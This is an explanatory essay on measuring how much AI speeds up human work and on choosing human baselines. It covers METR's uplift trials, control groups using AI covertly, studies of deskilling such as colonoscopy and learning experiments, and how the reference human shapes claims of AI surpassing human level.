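Even if participants submitted every task, the result would depend on which tasks were on their lists, because AI changes what people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer uses the freed time to write eight a day instead of four. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the increase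 in the value of the engineer's work lies somewhere between these two figures.

The gap widens as AI improves. If a code change took five hours without AI and one hour with it, METR calculates an uplift of 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. METR suspects that its trials captured a mix of old and new tasks, because developers listed their tasks knowing that they might or might not have AI. There were therefore several correct answers to how much AI speeds up programmers even before developers withheld any tasks, and withholding tasks could push the measured speedup below all of them.

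### Measuring the effect without asking anyone to give up AI

METR listed several possible replacements for its design. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might make people more willing to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work with AI on every task or on none would leave less room to choose between tasks, but it would deter even more developers and detect effects less reliably. METR has also published several estimates that avoid the no-AI condition, and each has weaknesses.

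One method uses records of work people have already done with AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and the analyst divided that estimate by the time the staff member spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

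This method has the opposite bias to the second trial, which lost tasks that people were unwilling to do without AI. The transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to do with AI, and some of that work would never have been done otherwise. In a small sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. The language model's time estimates were also usually longer than people's in METR's comparison of 34 estimates. METR therefore treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The trial's point estimates correspond to working about 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, so the range between the two methods' results is very wide, and the methods measured different people.

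Surveys are even cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median reported speedup was threefold, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR is wary of these answers because the developers in its first trial had overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that finding, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Surveys are also subject to self-selection, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

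In the same survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which gives a rough idea of what a no-AI condition might now cost. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model guessed what people earned, and some participants named sums larger than their whole estimated salary. If the figure is even roughly right, a trial would have to offer an engineer on $15,000 a month over $4,000 to make up for a month without AI. As AI improves, working without it also takes longer relative to working with it, so researchers who pay by the hour pay more for the same comparison.

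Researchers can also compare output before and after AI arrived. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line of code is as good and concise as before. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. The comparison has no control group, so it can't separate AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the company over those years.

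Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times deals with part of that problem, because the firms yet to adopt it serve as the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this for 718 firms, using 300 million records of programming activity, project management and meetings. AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the delay came from people having to review the code. The study did not require any engineer to give up AI, but it assumes that early and late adopters would have followed the same trends without AI, which random assignment would have ensured.

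METR's most recent experiment still assigns participants at random but no longer includes a group working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave every participant eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, which means training an already trained model further. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

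METR set the task in the pilot, so participants couldn't withhold tasks. They also had no reason to refuse over losing AI, because nobody had to work without it. But the result compares one AI model with another. To convert it into a gain over unaided work, someone would also have to measure how much Opus 4.6 helps on that task, which requires people to work without AI.

### Which tools the control group may use

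Comparing each new model with the last one creates a further difficulty, according to researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who run uplift studies, out of 53 approached. The interviewees worked on subjects including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour, and the 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about the companies' own unpublished studies.

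One interviewee described the difficulty as a "boiling frog" problem. If the reference point rises a little with every study, nobody notices how much performance has risen in total. Suppose each of five successive models makes people 1.2 times as productive as the one before. Five studies, each using the previous model as its control, would each measure a 20% gain, but none would show that the models had together made people about 2.5 times as productive.

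A fixed reference point eventually describes a way of working that has disappeared. Researchers also disagree about what "without AI" should mean. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limited the control group to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others gave it access to human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so the assistants' measured benefit depends on whether the control group keeps it. Two studies of the same model could report different gains simply because their control groups had different tools. The interviewees suggested setting standard lists of permitted tools for common settings and stating clearly which technology the AI is replacing.

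They also expected control participants to break the rules more often than in other fields. A patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug usually has no way to get it, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. "I expect cheating to be much more salient in LLM uplift studies," one said, especially where the controls have internet access. Controls can also benefit from AI without breaking any rule, if students or colleagues who have it pass on a solution or a way of working.

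Refusal and rule-breaking both become more likely as trials become more realistic. A short session in a supervised room is easy to police but shows little about how people use AI over months of ordinary work, while a long study in a real workplace gives the control group many chances to use AI or learn from those who do. Companies often release products in stages, and one interviewee suggested using this to form control groups. If practical limits determine who gets access first, the people still waiting can serve as controls without anyone having to give up access. This works only while they have no comparable AI from another source.

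### A laboratory trial that kept AI use low

A tightly controlled study can still keep most people to the rules. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. The 76 people assigned to work without them could use the internet, including search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post in them.

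Hong and colleagues enforced the rule mainly through the equipment. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on laptops and phones that the study supplied. For the controls, the researchers blocked all known AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines place above results. They also blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask for outside help, and the two groups worked in separate rooms. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, so the controls also knew how to use the tools they were denied.

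In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change any of the study's conclusions. Even if those four had received the full benefit of AI in a quarter of their sessions, it would have affected only about 1% of the control group's time.

The count relies on people admitting that they broke a rule, so it may be too low. The study blocked AI only on its own devices, so participants could have broken the rule by asking a chatbot about the work at home. Still, the contrast with METR's second trial is large. The novices had come in specifically to do tasks that the researchers had set, and most had no established way of using AI for laboratory work to give up. METR asked professionals to do work they cared about without their usual tools. Device blocks would have stopped those professionals from breaking the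 rule, but would not have persuaded them to join the trial or submit the tasks they were withholding.

### How AI use by controls dilutes the result

If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured effect is (1 − c) times the true effect, as with covert AI use in a human baseline. Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task without AI and 50% succeed with it, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. If 30% of the controls use AI as effectively as the AI group, the controls' success rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%, and the measured effect is 50 − 36 = 14 points.

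In METR's first trial, AI use appeared in 6% of the recordings, which by the same reasoning changes the estimated slowdown by only about one point. The loss is also smaller if controls benefit less from AI than the AI group does. If 30% of controls use AI but get half the benefit, perhaps because they use it briefly or have a weaker model, the measured effect is 17 points. The loss is larger if AI helps the rule-breakers most. Removing them from the data does not fully solve the problem, because they may differ from the other controls. If they turned to AI because they were struggling, removing them leaves a control group that is more capable than the AI group, so the trial again understates AI's benefit.

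Dilution also makes a real effect easier to miss. A trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 14-point one, and would need roughly twice as many participants to get back to 80%. If such a trial finds no significant effect, the reason may be AI use among the controls as much as any weakness in the model.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to buy a coding assistant will be too cautious if it relies on a diluted estimate, and will lose some productivity. In a study of dangerous capabilities, the same error leads to too little caution. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were meant to assess, at least in part, whether AI could help someone cause serious harm. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if a model raises novices' success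 at a hazardous task by 15 points or more. The true effect of 20 points is above that threshold, but the measured effect of 14 is below it, so the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

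## Whether relying on AI lowers unaided skill

If relying on AI has lowered people's unaided skill, a control group that obeys a ban on AI could still perform worse than similar people would have a few years earlier. Several experiments have found lower scores after people lose access to AI, while others have found no change or an improvement. Many of these experiments tested people within the hour, so they can't show whether a loss would last.

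Scores can fall after someone loses AI for at least four reasons, which differ in how easily the person could recover.

| What has changed | Example | What would restore the score |
|---|---|---|
| Less persistence | A student gives up on a hard problem after a minute | A rest, or a reward for trying |
| Disrupted work habits | A programmer has forgotten where to look things up | Some practice without AI |
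| Lost skill | A doctor misses growths they would once have noticed | Retraining |
| Skill never acquired | A junior programmer has never found a bug without AI | Learning it for the first time |

People should recover from low persistence and disrupted habits with practice. These can lower a baseline if researchers test people on their first day without AI, but a warm-up period would remove much of the error. Lost skill lowers a population's baseline until people retrain. Never acquiring a skill could have the largest effect in the long run, because people who trained with AI gradually replace those who trained without it. This is also the hardest effect to notice, since nobody's own performance declines.

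### Performance minutes after losing AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people lost an AI assistant without warning partway through a short session. In the first, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for controls, but more weak participants may have stayed in the AI group than in the control group.

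The second experiment dealt with that flaw. Everyone took a pretest of three easy fractions before the AI group got its assistant, and the researchers kept only people who solved at least one. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked solutions, which was removed when the AI group lost its assistant. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%. This gap of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36) is about a third of the gap in the first experiment, which suggests that much of the earlier difference came from who stayed in the study.

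The AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the controls skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences were clearer in a third experiment, which tested reading comprehension in 168 people. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while controls answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in correct answers, so about half of the gap would remain even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped. Careless attempts may explain some of the rest. Missed practice may also contribute, because the controls in the second experiment had just worked through 11 fraction problems themselves.

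Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and when they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls. The few who had ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the controls, although neither group had received any help. This suggests that those who ignored the AI were already more able or more motivated, even though the pretest found no significant difference. Similar selection may partly explain the low score among people who asked for answers.

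*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar result for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect could have vanished by the next day. They also told participants that pay didn't depend on correct answers. METR paid bonuses for success in some of its baselines, which gives people a reason to keep going. People may therefore lose much less persistence in a well-paid expert baseline than in an online session with flat pay.

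### Learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI interferes with learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% gap (0.74 standard deviations), and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more about debugging.

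Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and their average quiz scores were below 40%. Another twelve asked about concepts or requested explanations, and averaged 65% or more. Two of these, who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood it, averaged 86%. The groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the scores don't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

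In Shen and Tamkin's two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the control group used AI despite being told not to. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. If they had stayed on the original platform, control participants who copied from AI would probably have learned less too, and the researchers would have underestimated the harm.

A larger trial found a similar loss in schools. According to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye to practise with GPT-4, with a restricted AI tutor that gave hints, or with no AI. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those with no AI in practice, but about 17% lower on an unaided exam in the same session. The restricted tutor raised practice scores even more and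 did not lower exam scores.

Other trials found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller lead a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, so a test of essay writing might have given a less favourable result.

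AI can also coach people while they do all the work themselves. In a trial of 968 people described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), participants practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

Results for working professionals are mixed as well. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, summarises a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had worked with it outperformed the controls. Junior lawyers who had worked with it did no better than their controls on average, but more of them did either well or badly. A baseline average would not show this wider spread, and a small sample of junior lawyers would be less reliable because its results would depend more on who took part. Yao also cites a study in which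 call-centre workers were faster during outages of their AI assistant than before they first used it.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't observe AI use, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. Among ordinary users, those who showed stronger signs gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. He found no significant link among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants. These contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising. If so, a baseline drawn from contest winners would miss any decline among programmers in general.

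### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence of lost skill among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. These studies involve non-generative AI that marks possible growths on the live video while a doctor examines the bowel. Researchers often judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

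Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Healthcare in Europe, so inexperience can't explain the result.

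Margondai and colleagues summarise the published criticisms. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Nineteen doctors is a small sample to generalise from. Two secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should have lowered them too. The study could have been too small to detect a fall in advanced growths, which are rarer, but sample size explains the result for all adenomas less well.

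The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could also produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

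| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. That group also gained experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden a loss.

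The Norwegian figures also suggest how much the patient mix would have had to change to explain the Polish result. In the first two periods, doctors found polyps in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those examined because of symptoms. At these rates, detection would fall by six points if just over a fifth of all patients moved from the surveillance group to the symptom group. A change in patients could therefore explain part of the Polish result, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it. The fall also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

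Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They cite research in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. A doctor who alternates between working with and without AI might carry that habit into examinations without it, then lose the habit after a few weeks without AI. This would be a disrupted habit under the distinctions above. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

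There is some evidence that trainees who start with AI still learn to spot abnormalities themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later independent examinations than those trained conventionally. The comparison covered only six doctors and was not randomised.

### What earlier technologies did to skill

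Research on calculators is mostly reassuring about whether tools weaken the abilities they replace. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while one who pastes a word problem into a chatbot can skip that step too. The finding may therefore apply better to AI that gives hints than to AI that gives answers.

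The same paper cites a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. But people whose memory is failing may give up their computers and phones, so impairment could be causing the lower use. The result also concerns general impairment, and people without it can still get worse at a specific skill such as programming.

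Other technologies have had less encouraging effects. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. In aviation, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose faults and decide what to do next. If AI affects programmers in the same way, a test of routine coding could show no change while a test of debugging showed a clear fall. The wide gap on debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fits this pattern.

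For decades, chess players have trained with computers that can beat them. According to Yao, this training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to choose every move. Contests banned computers, so players also had to be able to win without one.

### From these studies to a lower human baseline

For AI dependence to lower human baselines, relying on AI must reduce unaided performance, and the reduction must last. It must affect the skills and people that baselines measure, and enough of those people must rely on AI in ways that reduce their skill. Researchers must also collect the baseline after the decline.

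There is good evidence that learners perform worse unaided after AI has done the work for them, but much weaker evidence that they do after it has explained or given hints. Surveys of AI use at work, such as Gallup's, count both kinds of use together, so they are a poor guide to how much skill has changed.

There is little evidence that the reduction lasts. The trials with the clearest losses tested people in the same session as they used AI. Contractor and Reyes waited a week and found a gain, and the Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after they stopped using AI. These studies used different tasks and people, so they don't prove that losses fade.

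Few participants resembled the experts who set demanding baselines. Most were students, online workers or programmers learning an unfamiliar library. The colonoscopy studies and the patent lawyer experiment tested experienced professionals, but one found a fall in unaided skill, one found no clear change and one found an improvement.

The likely effect on a profession's average skill also depends on how many of its members are affected. Suppose 40% of them let AI do most of their work, and their unaided scores fall by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the second fractions experiment. The profession's average would fall by 0.08 standard deviations. In a baseline of ten people, chance typically moves the average by about 0.32. If half the profession had instead trained with AI and fell short by 0.74 standard deviations, the gap in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the average would fall by 0.37. A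 loss that large would matter, but it would require a gap measured after at most 35 minutes of learning to persist through years of work.

A later decline in unaided skill can't change a baseline that researchers have already collected, such as the GPQA experts' score from 2023, so the choice between old and new baselines matters.

### Comparing people years apart

A stronger test would give the same unaided tasks to matched cohorts several years apart. Researchers would match people on training and years of experience, but not on current ability, because that would remove the difference they want to measure. They would keep the pay, time limits, tools and supervision the same, and keep the tasks secret between rounds. They would also need to record who refused to take part, since people who won't work without AI could otherwise be missing from the later cohort without anyone noticing.

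Each person would take one test at the start and an equivalent one after several days of practice without AI. If the later cohort's shortfall disappeared by the second test, low persistence or disrupted habits would be the likely cause. If it remained, work histories would help separate people who had lost a skill from those who had never learned it. Including tasks that AI does badly would help rule out causes that should affect every task, such as worse schooling.

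Such a study would need far more people than most baselines have. Each cohort would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 2,450 for a difference of 0.08.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. The researchers used data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform whose placement test is used by more than 400 American colleges and universities. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving objects on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters.

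To find out whether students also knew less, the researchers analysed 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests between 2020 and 2025. Their model was

log(p / (1 − p)) = δ + τ + β·S·T

where p is the chance of a correct answer, δ and τ adjust for the question and the quarter, S is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and T is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. They estimated β at −0.026, which over eleven quarters multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.286), or 0.75. If students had previously answered 70% of the word problems correctly, they would now answer about 64%.

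In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85% over the same period. A researcher who used only those results would have concluded that students were getting better at word problems. This is the clearest evidence that covert AI use can raise a human score at the same time as weaker unaided skill lowers it.

The supervised result is less certain than the headline figure suggests, because the confidence interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. The study did not observe AI use, and it measured learning time and test results in different students. The model compares word problems with graph problems, so it would also miss a decline that affected both. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

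PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, is a far larger repeated measurement, but its results are harder to interpret. Sawchuk (2026), in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, reports that students in most industrialised countries read worse in 2025 than three years earlier. AI is one of several possible causes. Downes (2026), in *PISA 2025*, notes that the OECD's announcement also mentions socio-economic factors and digital distraction, but not Covid. British students' reading scores held steady although they had access to the same chatbots, so access to AI can't be the whole explanation.

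Two university courses gave contrasting results. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* describes a course in which 2.1% to 5.7% of students failed each year from 2021 to 2024, when they took the exam at home and could use AI. In 2025, the course switched to a supervised exam and 18.4% failed. The increase may reflect the new format more than a loss of knowledge, because nobody knows how many of the 2021 students would have failed a supervised exam. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports that exam scores in an introductory programming course did not change significantly when the teachers began to allow AI. However, the teachers also introduced interviews about students' code, which may have kept students learning, and even the earliest cohort started after ChatGPT's release.

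Following the same people over time would avoid differences between cohorts, but such studies are still small. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at one institution three times in six months, with between 21 and 36 respondents each time. They had no control group. They also let participants use ChatGPT on the problems, so their results describe assisted performance.

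No published study appears to have repeated an expert AI baseline in this way. Even the GPQA experts took their test about a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so repeating it would not give a clean comparison with the time before chatbots. Supervised professional exams that used some of the same questions before and after the release may be a better starting point, if those questions stayed secret.

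## Which human an AI system should be compared with

A professional may now get one score without AI, a higher one with a chatbot and another with all the tools they use at work. Someone with the same training might have got a different unaided score before chatbots existed. All of these scores count as human performance, so "human level" means little unless researchers say which one they mean.

### Four reference humans

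Researchers have four main options: test people without AI today, use results from before generative AI was common, give people a fixed AI tool and state which one, or let professionals work as they now normally do. The table shows how the choice could affect a comparison with an AI system that scores 90% on a hypothetical test.

| Reference human | Human score | AI's lead | Question the comparison helps to answer |
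|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI today | 60% | 30 points | Could people do the task, or check the AI's answers, by themselves? |
| Person measured before generative AI | 65% | 25 points | How capable is the AI compared with a fixed level of human skill? |
| Person with a stated AI tool | 80% | 10 points | Does the AI go beyond what people can already do with that tool? |
| Professional working as usual | 90% | None | Would the work improve if the AI replaced the professional? |

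All four leads are accurate, but they suit different decisions. Tracking AI's raw capability over several years requires a fixed human reference, which favours human results from before generative AI. For tasks that nobody measured before then, people working without AI today are the closest substitute.

An employer who replaced staff with AI because it beats unaided people by 30 points would not improve quality, since the staff already work with AI and score 90%. The employer might still save money. METR (2026) accounts for cost with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent would make equal progress on a problem. The agent is the better value only for budgets below that amount.

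METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement, which gave the best agent it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, a horizon of $3,300. With the same agent results, the horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 worth of work per 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

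A new model's added risk should be measured against what a malicious person could do without it. That person probably has internet access and older AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting how much time participants had, and notes that they may need extra time, suitable tools and financial rewards to perform at their best. Without these, the baseline may be too low and the model may look more dangerous than it is. An additional comparison with people who have no AI would guard against the "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

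Whether errors in AI output are caught depends on the people who will check it. The skill engineers had at finding faults in 2021 offers no protection if engineers in 2026 can't find them. If the checkers will have an AI tool, researchers should test them both with and without it, because the tool may miss the errors the system makes.

Researchers also need to specify how familiar the people in the comparison are with the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project could be much faster, so beating METR's reference human is easier than beating an established employee.

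### The case for assisted baselines

Some researchers consider unaided baselines obsolete. They argue that a baseline should represent the realistic alternative to using an AI system, which in many jobs is now a person using AI. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about programmers. It compares them to steel made since the atomic tests of the 1940s and 1950s, which is slightly radioactive and so unsuitable for some scientific instruments. Programmers who have never relied on AI are hard to find, and they don't represent the people companies employ.

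The post gives a hypothetical example of a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and takes them 20 hours without AI in 2026. If people slowed down that much on every task, new baselines would make each model's time horizon 2.5 times as long, which equals about nine months of progress at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated. The evidence on deskilling gives little reason to expect a loss that large.

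*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use one generation of AI with people who use the next, as METR did in its November 2026 pilot, and comparing a model alone with people who use it. Neither comparison requires anyone to give up AI. When the post was published, none of the benchmarks it recommended had published scores for people working with AI.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, and that testing AI alone against people alone rewards systems that can replace workers and gives no credit for asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty or helping users learn. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI more accurate when working alone could make it a worse partner, because people found it harder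 to predict. They also point out that tests of whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon already evaluate a person and an AI together.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests for quick screening, use simulated users to try out designs, and use real participants for systems close to release. The simulated users would be AI models that imitate people, and the researchers accept that these models are likely to understate the biases, tiredness and variety of real users. Even accurate simulations couldn't supply a human baseline, because their scores would still be AI scores.

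The argument about incentives is a good reason to measure people working with AI, but not to stop measuring people without it. A human-AI team's score doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Assisted baselines can also hide progress. *WeirdML time horizons*, which applies METR's approach to another set of machine-learning tasks, specifies a typical AI researcher working without AI. It notes that giving people AI help would shorten the measured horizon. If a new model doubled the unaided time horizon and also let people work twice as fast as they had with the old one, the horizon measured against assisted people wouldn't change.

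### When users copy the AI

In the table above, the AI and the professionals who use it both score 90%. The professionals may have kept up with the AI, or they may be copying its answers. If they are copying, the equal scores hide the 30-point gap between the AI and unaided people.

Copying narrows the gap between the AI and its users, as it does when people use AI covertly, although here nobody has broken a rule. If users took half their answers from the AI, regardless of the question, its 30-point lead would shrink to 15 points. If they copied every answer, they would tie with the AI however good or bad it was. For example, an AI that scored 40% would tie with users who would have scored 60% without it.

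Real users don't copy everything an AI tells them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly without AI. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised their performance by an average of 16 percentage points, and the stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24. The gap between the two models was much larger when they worked alone, so a test of assisted people would have understated it. Users also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they must have gained more than correct answers to copy.

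People assisted by an AI can also converge on its way of judging. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested experts who mark arousals, or brief disturbances, in sleep recordings. AI help raised their average score from 0.42 to 0.56 and cut the standard deviation between them from 0.09 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed arousals and false alarms. These scores measured agreement with the standard the AI was trained on. When the researchers scored the experts against an expert consensus instead, AI help made no measurable difference. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the experts had become better, when they had at least partly adopted the AI's standard.

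### Human level as a moving threshold

The choice of reference human also affects claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most definitions describe by comparison with people. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google's, AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a more specific comparison, requiring AI to match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills. None of these short definitions specifies what tools the person has.

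Critics consider this a serious gap. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that if a definition doesn't specify which humans it means, anyone claiming that an AI meets it can choose a group that is easy to beat. In the invented test, a company could claim its AI was well above human level, while a sceptic could cite the professionals' score to dispute this.

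In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They acknowledge that both thresholds move, because better technology and education make people more capable. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work.

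Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with humans using the technology of 2010, which stops the threshold from moving. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should be perhaps ten times as fast. The 2010 date rules out help from modern AI, but nobody could run this comparison because it would take well over 100,000 years of human work for one problem.

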